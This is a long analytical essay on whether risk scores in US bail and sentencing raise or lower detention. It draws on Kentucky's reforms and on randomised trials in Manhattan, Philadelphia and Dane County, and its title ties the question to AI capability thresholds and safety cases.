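# Whether risk assessment tools reduce or expand detention, and what that implies for AI capability thresholds and safety cases

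## What a risk score can do to the number of people detained

Risk assessment in criminal justice means estimating how likely a person is to cause a specified harm in the future. A risk instrument is a fixed procedure that makes this estimate by turning facts about the person, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, into a number or a rank. American courts and agencies use risk instruments when they decide whom to jail before trial, whom to send to prison, whom to parole and, in some states, whom to confine in a secure facility after a prison sentence ends. The American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation, counted at least six states that used pretrial instruments statewide and at least 28 that used sentencing instruments. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) reports that a quarter of the US population lived somewhere with a pretrial instrument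 in 2017, up from a tenth four years earlier.

Many reformers supported risk assessment tools because they expected judges to jail fewer people. Critics expected the scores to make detention easier to defend and therefore more common. There is now a similar disagreement about artificial intelligence. Some AI developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either might hold back a release or make it easier to justify. Courts began using risk scores before AI developers adopted these practices, and some courts recorded how many people were detained.

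### Bail, detention and sentencing

After being arrested and charged, a defendant in the United States goes before a judge for a first hearing. The judge can send the defendant home until trial, attach conditions, set bail, or order jail. Bail is security, usually money, that defendants put up to guarantee that they will return to court. People who cannot raise the sum often pay a fee to a commercial bond company, which guarantees the bail for them, and people who cannot raise the fee stay in jail. Non-financial release lets defendants leave without paying first, but it may still come with a curfew, regular reporting to an officer, or a GPS ankle monitor.

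Pretrial detention is jail for people not yet convicted of the charge against them. *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, by Ursino, Hamilton and Kigirl, cites a 2023 count of over 400,000 such people in US city and county jails. Most are held because they cannot pay bail. *Danger Ahead*, a March 2018 draft article by Koepke and Robinson, gives 2009 figures showing that 38 percent of felony defendants in the 75 largest counties stayed in jail until their cases ended, and that about nine in ten of those had a bail amount they could not pay.

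The other route into jail is preventive detention, in which a judge refuses to release a defendant on any terms because the defendant seems likely to commit crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in *United States v. Salerno* in 1987. Judges had long detained defendants they thought dangerous by setting bail they knew the defendants could not pay. So when a state replaces money bail with risk scores, some of its new detention orders will apply to people who would previously have been jailed on unpayable bail. A jump in the number of people "detained without bail" may therefore be a poor measure of how the total number of people in jail has changed.

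Sentencing follows a conviction. Sentencing guidelines are rules, often laid out as a grid, that set a range of punishment based on the offence and the offender's record. They may be binding or advisory. States that use risk scores in sentencing add them to the guidelines or to the report the judge reads, and the score can affect whether the offender goes to prison and for how long.

### From score to decision

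Developers build an instrument from records of past defendants. They find facts associated with rearrest or missed court dates and give each fact a weight. In an example from Koepke and Robinson, a defendant under thirty gets three points and an older defendant gets one. The points add up to a score. Most pretrial instruments use logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old.

A risk score has no effect until someone attaches consequences to it. This requires cutoffs, which are the scores at which the recommended or required treatment changes, and a decision framework, which is the set of rules that ties an action to each score. For example, New Jersey's original framework called for one visit and one phone call a month to a supervising officer, plus a curfew or travel limits, for people who scored four for new arrests and three for missed court dates.

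Developers cannot set a tool's cutoffs through statistical analysis of arrest records alone, because someone has to decide how many people a county should jail to prevent one crime. The resulting labels differ greatly from ordinary usage. Green found "high risk" categories whose members' rearrest rates were as low as 3.8 percent. An advocate who worked on bail reform across many jurisdictions told Koepke and Robinson that many officials, when asked what "high risk" meant in their own courts, said they did not know. Others guessed that it meant a better than even chance of reoffending, which is far too high even for the top category.

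Judges can usually depart from the framework's recommendation, which is called an override. Overrides can go in either direction, but they don't necessarily cancel out. In one juvenile system that Green describes, judges often overrode recommendations to release and rarely overrode recommendations to detain, and detention rose sharply. Other judges give the score little weight. The studies in *Judging Risk* found that use of risk scores varied widely even in Virginia, whose sentencing instrument has been praised as a national model.

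### What "imperfect" means

A risk instrument can rank groups usefully and still predict individuals poorly. Koepke and Robinson report that among defendants in category 3 of a Colorado pretrial instrument, 31 percent were rearrested and 23 percent missed a court date. These rates are useful if defendants in the lower categories do better. But a county that jailed everyone in category 3 to prevent new arrests would hold 69 people who would not have been rearrested for every 31 who would have been, and it could not use the score to tell them apart.

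The usual measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies covering 597,665 people. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The instrument with the most such studies, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, had a median AUC of 0.65. At that level, a tool misranks about 35 of every 100 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not. Small studies and studies co-written by an instrument's developers tended to report better performance.

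Calibration is how closely the risk an instrument estimates matches the rate that then occurs. An instrument can rank people well by risk even if all its estimates are too high. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, an instrument for sexual reoffending. In the larger study, the instrument's estimates implied 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

Koepke and Robinson think pretrial instruments will err in the same direction because developers train them on records from older bail systems. They call the results "zombie predictions". If a county has since begun texting defendants before their court dates, more of them will turn up, and an instrument trained on the years without reminders will overestimate how many will miss court. The effect on detention depends on how the county defines its cutoff. Inflated estimates put more people above a cutoff set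 at a fixed probability, but inflating everyone's estimate equally doesn't change who is above a cutoff set at a percentile. COMPAS, a widely used commercial instrument, scores people by percentile, sorting them into ten equal groups.

### Counting the people detained

Let N be the number of eligible cases, q the share of them that score above the cutoff, a the detention rate among those flagged people and b the detention rate among everyone else. The number of people detained is then

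D = N[qa + (1 − q)b]

This is true by definition, but different people largely control the quantities in it. Police and prosecutors have the most influence over N, whoever sets the cutoff controls q, and judges control a and b through their overrides.

In a hypothetical county, judges held 400 of 1,000 defendants in the year before the county adopted a risk assessment tool. The county sets a cutoff that flags a quarter of defendants, and its framework recommends jail for them and release for the rest. An analyst who scores the earlier year's defendants finds that judges held 70 percent of those the tool would have flagged and 30 percent of the others.

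| Situation | N | q | a | b | People detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instrument, scored in retrospect | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 400 |
| After, judges comply fully | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 250 |
| After, judges override often | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 425 |
| The same, with more cases | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 510 |

When judges fully comply with the instrument, detention falls by more than a third. In the third row, detention rises even though the instrument, cutoff and accuracy are the same, because judges have become stricter with high scorers and treат low scorers exactly as before.

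The low scorers affect the total more because there are three times as many of them. A change of one percentage point in b changes the total by 7.5 people, compared with 2.5 for a. If judges jail every flagged defendant, they need to override only one in five release recommendations to bring the total back to 400. Lowering the cutoff to flag 40 percent of defendants instead of 25 also brings the total back to 400, even if judges follow every recommendation.

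In the last row, the detention rate (the share of eligible people held) stays at 42.5 percent while the number held rises by 85. The increase may come from more arrests, or from police booking people they used to send home with a citation, rather than from the instrument. Reporting only the rate would hide those 85 people, but reporting only the number would make the instrument look responsible for them.

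D also leaves out how long people are held. If the county holds 400 people for 30 days each over a year, they fill about 33 beds on an average day. If it holds 425 people for 20 days each, they fill about 23. The county could then accurately report either that it detained more people or that its jail population fell. The number of people scored differs from both measures, and can double when the county extends scoring to a new class of cases, even if no additional people are jailed.

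D also leaves out supervision. Net widening is the extension of supervision or control to people who would otherwise have been left alone. A framework with several grades of monitoring makes this easy, because every score must be assigned a grade and most grades carry conditions. In New Jersey in 2017, 26.4 percent of defendants went into the second-heaviest grade of monitoring, against a projected 9.8 percent. This suggests net widening, but a missed projection is weaker evidence than a comparison with what those same defendants would have faced under the old system, where many would have had to pay bail. Supervision can also lead to detention. Koepke and Robinson cite several studies in which lower-risk defendants did worse with conditions than without, and a defendant who breaks a curfew may be jailed for it.

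### Two predictions

The optimists' best estimates come from a policy simulation that economists published in 2018. They used machine learning to predict which defendants would offend if released, then simulated courts releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first. In the simulation, courts could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. They could achieve either gain while also reducing racial disparities.

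Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the economists relied partly on courts' near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the economists could roughly estimate how the defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved by looking at those whom only lenient judges release.

In the invented county, a 41.9 percent cut would reduce the number of detainees from 400 to about 232. But the simulation replaces the judges with a release rule. In the identity, this means setting a to 1 and b to 0, then choosing q so that crime does not rise. The result shows how much improvement is possible if everyone follows the ranking, with no overrides. Officials could also use the ranking to reduce crime while detaining as many people as before. That would be just as good a use of the tool, but it would not reduce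 detention.

The pessimists' central idea is the legitimation effect, in which a practice increases because an instrument makes it easier to justify. Koepke and Robinson argue that this could happen in stages. If courts are to base release on risk instead of money, judges first need explicit authority to detain people judged risky. Granting it would take a constitutional amendment in the 23 states that still guarantee a broad right to bail. The scores then make "dangerousness" seem scientific, though nobody has properly defined it, and lawyers leave its meaning to statisticians, much as they once left it to psychiatrists who said they could not predict it. Later, harsher officials inherit both the authority to detain and the risk assessment tools.

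Bail law offers a possible precedent for how allowing predictions of danger in a few cases can lead to their wider use. In 1966 Congress passed a bail law to get poor defendants out of jail. It let judges consider dangerousness only in a few situations, chiefly capital cases. Three years later Attorney General John Mitchell argued that if judges could predict danger in those cases, they could do it in others. A 1970 statute for the District of Columbia gave judges that power, and by 1984 Congress and nearly two-thirds of the states had made danger a factor in bail decisions. But crime was rising and the political climate had changed, so Mitchell might well have won even without the 1966 exception.

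Green goes further, arguing that a procedure that looks fair makes its outcomes look fair, which removes the appetite for larger change. Green calls this "losing by winning", a phrase borrowed from critics of rights litigation, and compares it to the federal sentencing guidelines, which Congress made mandatory in 1984 to rein in biased judges and which led to more imprisonment and wider racial disparities. The parallel is inexact because, by Green's own account, the guidelines had these effects largely by moving power from judges to prosecutors, which is a different mechanism from making prison easier to justify.

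In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt (2015) mainly objects that risk scores will worsen racial imbalance in prisons, because they rely on criminal history, which tracks race, with a "ratchet effect" on anyone in a high-risk group. He grants that scores give officials political cover for letting prisoners out. An earlier paper of the same title (Harcourt, 2010) recommends admitting fewer people to prison rather than shortening terms by prediction. These arguments could all be right in a state whose prison population was falling, so people overstate the case when they list Harcourt, as they often do, among those who predicted more detention.

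### What each side would have to show

Optimists need to show that the reductions in detention found in simulations also happen in real courts, which a good AUC cannot establish. They need evidence from jurisdictions where judges who received scores released more of the low-scoring defendants, where the cutoff did not change after the first notorious crime by a released defendant, and where the total number of people detained fell without a rise in crime or missed court dates.

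The legitimation argument is right only if the instrument increases detention by making it easier to justify. The third row of the table, where a rises and b stays the same, shows roughly how that would look in a courtroom. But the same pattern could appear if judges had simply learned something true about the high scorers. Kentucky's judges showed a different pattern, releasing more low scorers and fewer high scorers.

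The pessimists' case as Koepke and Robinson state it has a further difficulty, because they would count a rise in detention without bail as a danger even if total detention fell. Their position is coherent, since a person with no route to release has lost something that a person with an unpaid bail of $500 has not. But a fall in total detention cannot refute it, and a rise in no-bail detention cannot by itself support the claim that instruments put more people in jail, so the two claims need separate counts. Green's standard is stricter still, since it judges reforms by whether they move society away from prisons altogether, and a ten percent cut in the jail population would not meet it.

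Comparing a county's jail before and after it adopts an instrument reveals little about the instrument's effect, because counties seldom adopt one by itself. They tend to introduce it along with limits on money bail, court reminders or new supervision programmes, and often because the jail was already full or public opinion had already shifted. Koepke and Robinson's own Maryland example has this problem. In Montgomery County, which used an instrument, the share of defendants held without bail after a first appearance rose from 3.4 percent to 19.3 percent in about a year. During that year, in July 2017, a new rule from the state's highest court required judges to consider non-financial conditions first. The share held without bail was about a quarter across Maryland, where only a few counties used an instrument, so the rule could account for all of Montgomery County's rise.

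The comparison lacks an estimate of what would have happened without the instrument. Suppose the invented county goes from 400 detainees to 425 while a similar county with no instrument goes from 400 to 460. If the two would otherwise have moved together, the instrument kept 35 people out of jail, even though detention rose. If the second county had instead fallen to 350, the same assumption would imply that the instrument added 75 detainees. A court can get a more reliable estimate by giving judges the score in a random half of cases. But that experiment measures only what judges do with a score, and much of the legitimation argument is about what legislatures do later.

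## Kentucky: mandatory scores and automatic release

Kentucky has used risk scores at bail in three ways. Before June 2011, judges could choose whether to consider a defendant's score. A state law then required them to consider it and recommended a decision for most defendants. In 2013, the courts also began releasing some low-level arrestees automatically, without asking a judge. The researchers Megan Stevenson and Alex Albright have used the state's court records to estimate what changed.

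In Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who is a court employee, collects information about each person booked into jail and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the call and without prosecutors reviewing the case first. Judges mostly choose among release on recognizance (which involves no money), unsecured bail (a sum defendants may owe later if they miss court or commit a crime), and ordinary money bail. Kentucky outlawed commercial bail bonding in 1976, so defendants given money bail must find the full amount themselves or get it from people they know (Albright 2025, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*).

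### House Bill 463

In 2011 Kentucky's risk assessment tool was a checklist that court staff had built from the state's own records. It added points for factors such as a pending case, an earlier missed court date or the lack of a verified local address. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 to 24 was high. Officers told judges the level but not the points.

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the number of people incarcerated by the state had grown for a decade. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. Judges could still override the default by giving a reason. According to an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), saying "flight risk" to the officer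 on the phone was enough.

The bill was lenient because of where legislators put the cutoff. About 90 percent of cases fell in the low or moderate levels, although judges had been sparing only 32 percent of defendants money bail. Albright calculates that to keep leniency unchanged, legislators would have had to recommend release for scores below 4, not below 14. With a cutoff of 2, the same checklist would have recommended release for fewer people than judges were already sparing money bail.

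### Less cash bail, but only slightly more release

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed about one million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016 and looked for a break in the trend when the law took effect in June 2011. This method assumes that bail and release would otherwise have continued on their earlier trends, which is reasonable for the months around that date but less so for each later year. The law also changed arrests as well as bail, so judges may have seen a somewhat different set of defendants afterwards, and Stevenson's figures reflect the whole law rather than the scores alone.

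Judges changed their bail decisions immediately, and non-financial release rose from 21 percent of defendants to 34 percent. But the share of defendants who got out within three days, whether or not they paid, rose only from 63 percent to 67 percent.

The gap exists because many of the people newly spared cash bail would have paid it. A defendant who could borrow $300 to pay a $300 bail was out within three days under either system. The law saved that defendant the money but did not reduce detention. On Stevenson's figures, 13 more defendants in every 100 were released without paying first, but only four more were released within three days, so roughly nine of the 13 would have been released within three days anyway. This estimate is rough because both figures are net changes across defendants, some of whom were treated more leniently and others more harshly.

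Albright's later data on low-level arrestees fit this explanation. Judges still required money bail for about a third of them, and 49 percent of those defendants got out within a day. The rest stayed longer, though the typical bail was only a few hundred dollars. Some defendants can easily pay that amount while others stay in jail because they can't, and counting bail orders doesn't distinguish between them.

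The share of defendants still in jail after three days fell from 37 percent to 33 percent, a reduction of about 11 percent. Even though Kentucky had recommended release without cash for nine defendants in ten, this was much smaller than the reduction of up to 41.9 percent in the economists' simulation, which allowed no overrides.

Release within three days rose for low- and moderate-risk defendants and fell for high-risk defendants. Critics of risk scores would predict that fall, since a "high risk" label gives a judge a reason to hold someone. It had little effect on the overall release rate because the high-risk group was so small. With a tenth of cases in that group, its detention rate would have to rise by nine percentage points to offset a one-point fall among everyone else. If the legislature had set the cutoff so that half of defendants counted as high risk, the same behaviour by judges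 could easily have raised overall detention.

The rate of missed court dates rose from 7.6 percent to 9.6 percent. The extra people released were too few to explain the whole increase, since they would have had to miss court at a rate of roughly 40 to 50 percent. More likely, some of it came from people who would also have been released under the old system, but with a few hundred dollars of their own at stake. Either way, missed court dates rose as detention fell, although the simulation had suggested a court might reduce detention without such an increase.

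### Erosion

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase in non-financial release had disappeared, according to The Intercept's report on Stevenson's study. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. The state's tool rated one man charged with burglary as moderate risk, which made release without cash the default, but a judge set his bail at $15,000. He could not pay, spent six months in jail and pleaded guilty.

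The overall release rate fell further, and by 2015 it was below its level before the law, even though judges were still sparing more defendants cash bail than they had in 2010. Judges' return to old habits can't fully explain this, because even a complete return would only have brought the release rate back to where it began. Something else must have pushed it lower, perhaps higher bail amounts or more serious charges. Stevenson's data don't show what would have happened without the law, and release might have fallen even further. The 2015 figure is therefore good evidence that the law did not produce a lasting fall in detention, but only weak evidence that the law increased it.

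A researcher who had stopped collecting data in 2012 would have reported a modest success. Evaluations that cover only a year or two after a reform, including some of the more rigorous ones, may also miss later changes.

### A new instrument and a misleading early report

In 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores nine factors to estimate the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA from 750,000 observations. Kentucky was the first state to try it, and New Jersey and many counties followed. Stevenson found that the switch had little effect on release, which would be expected if the decision framework matters more than the scoring formula. The new tool moved some borderline defendants into different risk categories, but judges kept the same default and the same freedom to ignore it.

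The foundation had reported much better results after the first six months, including less crime by released defendants. Stevenson traced the apparent improvement to truncation. The data ended before some outcomes had time to occur, and defendants scored with the PSA had had less time to be rearrested than the earlier defendants in the comparison.

This error can be large. Suppose that 10 percent of released defendants are rearrested during a six-month case, spread evenly over the six months, and that a new instrument has no effect. Defendants enter the system at a steady rate, and an analyst counts rearrests six months after the launch. By then, defendants have been free for anywhere from a few days to six months, with an average of three months, so about 5 percent of them will have been rearrested. The rate for the previous year's completed cases was 10 percent, so the rearrest rate would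 appear to have halved.

An analyst can avoid this truncation bias by counting rearrests over the same fixed period for both groups, say 90 days after release, and leaving out anyone released less than 90 days before the data end. This delays publication. Truncation makes the newest reform look better than it is while other jurisdictions are deciding whether to copy it.

### The effect of a recommendation

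Stevenson's estimates don't show which part of House Bill 463 changed judges' behaviour. Judges may have learned something from the risk scores, or they may have responded to the recommendation that came with them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to separate the two. The attempt was possible because Kentucky's officers already calculated risk levels, and could give them to judges, before the law. In June 2011 the law added a recommendation without changing the calculation.

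Albright compared cases that gained a recommendation (low and moderate risk) with cases that did not (high risk), before and after the law. Decisions to set bail without upfront money rose by about 50 percent for the low- and moderate-risk cases. The comparison is informative only if the two groups would have moved together without the law. They did move together before it, but Albright had less than three months of data to check this because the state had changed its scoring method that March. High-risk defendants got lenient bail about as often after the law as before it, so a drop in their rate does not explain the gap. Stevenson's finding that fewer of them got out within three days can still be right, because judges could have demanded more money, such as $5,000 instead of $500, without changing the type of bail.

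A second comparison used defendants on either side of the cutoff. Those with 13 points and those with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 received a recommendation for release. The two groups had also differed before the law, because those with 13 points were labeled "moderate" while those with 14 were labeled "high" and were more likely to have a felony record. Albright therefore measured the jump in lenient bail at the cutoff before and after the law, and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one. The recommendation raised lenient bail by about 40 percent for moderate-risk cases near the cutoff.

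There was still a problem with both estimates. The law made judges consider the risk level, and some may have ignored it before. For those judges the score was new information, and part of the measured effect belonged to it. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. If judges had always used the labels, the jump in leniency at that boundary should have been the same before and after the law. It was somewhat smaller before, which implied that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for the remainder left a recommendation effect of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. (The 2024 version of the study had put it at 50 percent.)

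Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, meaning no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too. This is perhaps the study's most persuasive result, because judges would hardly have needed a score to see that these people were low risk.

### Why judges followed it

The recommendation made a large difference even though judges could override it with two words and may already have had the information. Albright attributes this to liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but no one finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for the visible mistake with the legislature.

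Albright's 2024 version sets this out as a small model. Let p be the chance that a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, and M the cost to the judge if that happens. Let r be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and K the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge sets money bail when

pM > rK

For example, if p = 0.1, M = 50, r = 0.5 and K = 8, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release reduces the judge's share of the blame, so that M falls to 35, the left side drops to 3.5. The judge then releases the defendant, even though p, the judge's estimate of the risk, is unchanged.

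Some anecdotal evidence supports this. After bail reform in New York City, judges there often announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But Albright claims only that the results are consistent with the theory, and Kentucky's natural experiment can't rule out explanations other than blame. Judges may think they have a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or they may take whichever option doesn't require them to state a reason, particularly on a call lasting a few minutes.

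Judges also differed in how they responded. In the 2024 version, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mostly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less inclined to follow it. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges in those places less protection from political criticism.

The liability theory closely resembles the legitimation effect that critics of risk scores describe, except that here release became easier to defend. It should work in the other direction too. A judge who releases a defendant despite a recommendation to detain takes on extra blame when something goes wrong. Albright gives the example of the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail killed six people. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the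 man's risk assessment. Kentucky's results therefore support the critics' mechanism but count against the assumption that it must lead to more detention.

The Intercept describes a later Kentucky bill that would have required judges to detain people with high scores and ended the obligation to release people with low ones. The bill never got out of committee. It was close to what Koepke and Robinson feared, that later officials would use a tool adopted for leniency to make the system harsher. One failed bill is weak evidence either way, but it does show that the tool's opponents could use its scores as the basis for a harsher proposal.

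### Automatic release

While judges were gradually departing from the default, Kentucky's courts were developing a programme called Administrative Release. The pretrial officer checked whether an arrested person was eligible and, if so, released them on recognizance without calling the judge. A few counties piloted the programme in 2013, most joined during 2016, and it became mandatory statewide in January 2017.

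The score was one of three conditions for automatic release, and most people who didn't qualify were excluded by their charges. The arrest had to be an ordinary one, not, for example, one on a warrant for missing court. Every charge had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance. The person's combined PSA score had to be below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had previously been jailed for a misdemeanour would score 8 and not qualify.

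Only about 34 percent of cases had eligible charges, while 68 percent were ordinary arrests and 75 percent had low enough scores. About 21 percent met all three conditions. Dropping the score requirement could have extended the programme to at most another 13 percent of cases, because the charge list would still have excluded the rest. People charged with felonies could not be released automatically, however low their scores. Anyone who did not qualify for automatic release went to a judge as before, so nobody was detained because of a high score by itself.

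Albright compared eligible with ineligible cases in the same county, before and after the county joined the programme. The main sample covers 99 of Kentucky's 120 counties and about 137,000 cases. Eligible and ineligible defendants had followed parallel trends before the programme began, which supports the comparison.

| Outcome for eligible cases | Before | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
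| Released on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Released within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average hours in jail | 48.9 | −20.7 hours |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| Rearrested before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points (not statistically significant) |

Total hours in detention fell by 43 percent, a far larger proportional effect than House Bill 463 had, even though it came from a group who mostly got out quickly anyway. The first row of the table shows that judges had been releasing only one in five people with minor charges and low scores without a financial condition, so there was much room for that share to rise.

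The programme was small in absolute terms. Eligible defendants had been spending about 520,000 hours a year in jail, enough to fill 59 beds around the clock. The programme saved about 223,000 hours, or roughly 25 beds across 99 counties. People facing minor charges don't stay long, so even a large percentage cut in their detention frees few beds. They may still lose their jobs because of an extra day or two in jail.

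Part of the drop in jail time came from skipping the phone call to the judge, which got people out sooner even when the judge would have set unsecured bail. To isolate the effect of money, Albright compared counties that had relied heavily on money bail before the programme with counties that had relied on unsecured bail. Dropping the money requirement got 47 percent of the affected defendants out within a day when they would otherwise have stayed longer. But 12 percent of those who would have come to court under money bail now missed a date, and 4.6 percent of those who would have avoided rearrest under money bail were now rearrested. The rearrest result depends on the estimation method. If it is right, eliminating money bail spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest.

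Replacing unsecured bail with release on recognizance made almost no difference to misconduct. Defendants seem to care about money the court already holds but little about money it might try to collect later. This supports the explanation of the rise in missed court dates after House Bill 463. In the automatic programme, too, there were not enough newly released people to account for the increase, because they would have had to miss court more than 70 percent of the time.

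Whether the programme was worthwhile depends on how one weighs missed court dates against time in detention. For each additional missed court date, eligible defendants spent 26 fewer days in detention in total. Albright estimates that the programme saved the government money. Its effect on rearrest is more uncertain than the headline result suggests. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.28 percentage points to a rise of 1.68, which would be a 20 percent increase on the earlier rate.

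Judges did not become harsher with ineligible defendants to make up for the automatic releases. As far as Albright could tell from the records, police did not make more arrests, and officers did not manipulate who counted as eligible. So the fall in detention among low-level arrestees was not offset by more detention elsewhere in the system.

The score's own effect is harder to determine, because the study does not compare the programme with a version that used only the list of charges. Such a version might have cut detention by more, because more people would have qualified, but it might also have led to more missed court dates. Perhaps the score's main contribution was political, if the state's Supreme Court would not have ordered automatic release without some screen for risk, but Albright does not test that.

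A better-supported explanation for the size of the effect is that no judge made the decision. Albright cites a reform elsewhere that left the decision to officials' discretion and increased release on recognizance by 11 percentage points, about a fifth of the effect in Kentucky. Campaigners in Illinois drew the same conclusion from earlier reforms that had relied on judges' discretion. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023 with fixed rules that took options away from judges, and a study Albright cites found that daily jail populations fell by 16 to 18 percent.

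## Randomised and overnight tests in New York, Wisconsin and Texas

Kentucky's 2011 law applied to every defendant from the same day, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done without it. A few courts have made this estimate easier by randomly choosing the cases in which judges receive a score or a recommendation. One Texas county adopted a score overnight, which let researchers compare people booked into jail just before and just after the change.

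### Manhattan and Philadelphia

The new Vera Foundation began the Manhattan Bail Project in 1961 to try to get poor defendants released without bail. *Evolution of a Bail Reform* (Friedman, 1976) describes the project's aim as greater justice for the poor. Law students interviewed people awaiting a first hearing and gave them points for ties to the city, such as a settled address, a job, or relatives they lived with or often saw. They deducted points for past convictions. Staff then checked the answers, often by telephoning someone the defendant had named. Defendants with at least five points and a local address qualified for a recommendation that the judge release them on recognizance, unless they faced one of the most serious charges.

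The project split the qualifying defendants at random into two groups. Staff gave the judge a recommendation and the facts behind it for defendants in the first group, and no information about those in the second. Ares, Rankin and Sturz published the early results in 1963. Judges released about 60 percent of the first group on recognizance, compared with about 15 percent of the second.

This effect is very large, but the score alone didn't produce it. The judge also received checked information that courts rarely had, and a recommendation from an organisation willing to vouch for the defendant. No group got the points without the recommendation, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. It also couldn't have detected the harm that critics of risk scores fear, because everyone in both groups had scored well. Vera's *New Areas for Bail Reform* (1968) concludes more narrowly from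 the project that many accused people will come back to court without bail.

Philadelphia ran a test in the 1980s that included high-risk defendants. Researchers randomly chose which judges would use new bail guidelines, which combined a risk score with the seriousness of the charge, and followed 1,800 defendants. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, a review by Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), reports that judges with the guidelines released more low-risk defendants, but overall detention did not change. Rearrest rates within 90 days were also about the same, at 10 percent with the guidelines and 11 percent without. When judges departed from the guidelines, they were usually harsher. Philadelphia kept the guidelines, but the political climate later changed, judges overrode them very often and detention rose.

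### Dane County, Wisconsin

Dane County tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, call it the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from the county's decision framework. A court employee assigned case numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number was next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

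In Wisconsin, which has no commercial bail bonds, the main choice at these hearings was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets defendants leave on a signed promise to return. In the interim results, which cover 1,891 defendants, judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 defendants without a PSA (74.8 percent) and to 705 of the 948 with one (74.4 percent). The margin of error on that difference is about four percentage points either way. The interim data therefore rule out an effect anywhere near as large as Manhattan's, but a change as large as the four-point rise in release that followed Kentucky's law could have gone undetected.

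Judges responded to the PSA, but the total number of defendants given cash bail hardly changed. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that judges' decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it (standard error 2.0 points). The share of defendants given cash bail fell from 15 percent to 11 percent where the framework recommended a signature bond, and rose from 43 percent to 52 percent where it recommended cash bail. The second group was smaller, so the two changes almost cancelled out.

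If judges had followed the framework more closely, they would have required cash bail from more people, because it recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while judges without the PSA imposed it on 25 percent. Dane County had, perhaps unintentionally, adopted a framework harsher than its judges, whereas Kentucky's legislature had set its cutoff so that the default was far more lenient than its judges.

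Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported the final results to the county in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Higher scores still made judges harsher. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. But the PSA made no statistically significant difference to days in jail, missed court dates or racial disparities. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without.

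Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations for why defendants' behaviour didn't change. The first is that the PSA didn't distinguish risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail rarely affects what defendants do. They estimate that only about five percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that figure applied to the defendants whose bail the PSA changed, then changing the bail decision in one case in ten would alter the outcome in only one case in 200, which would be very hard for a trial to detect.

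Neither explanation accounts for the days in jail, since more cash bail should keep more people detained whether or not it deters crime. One possible reason is the cancellation in the interim data. Another is that most of the extra cash bail for defendants who scored 5 was $500 or less, which some of them could presumably pay.

### Did the score make judges more accurate?

A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. As in Kentucky, only the first kind of error is visible.

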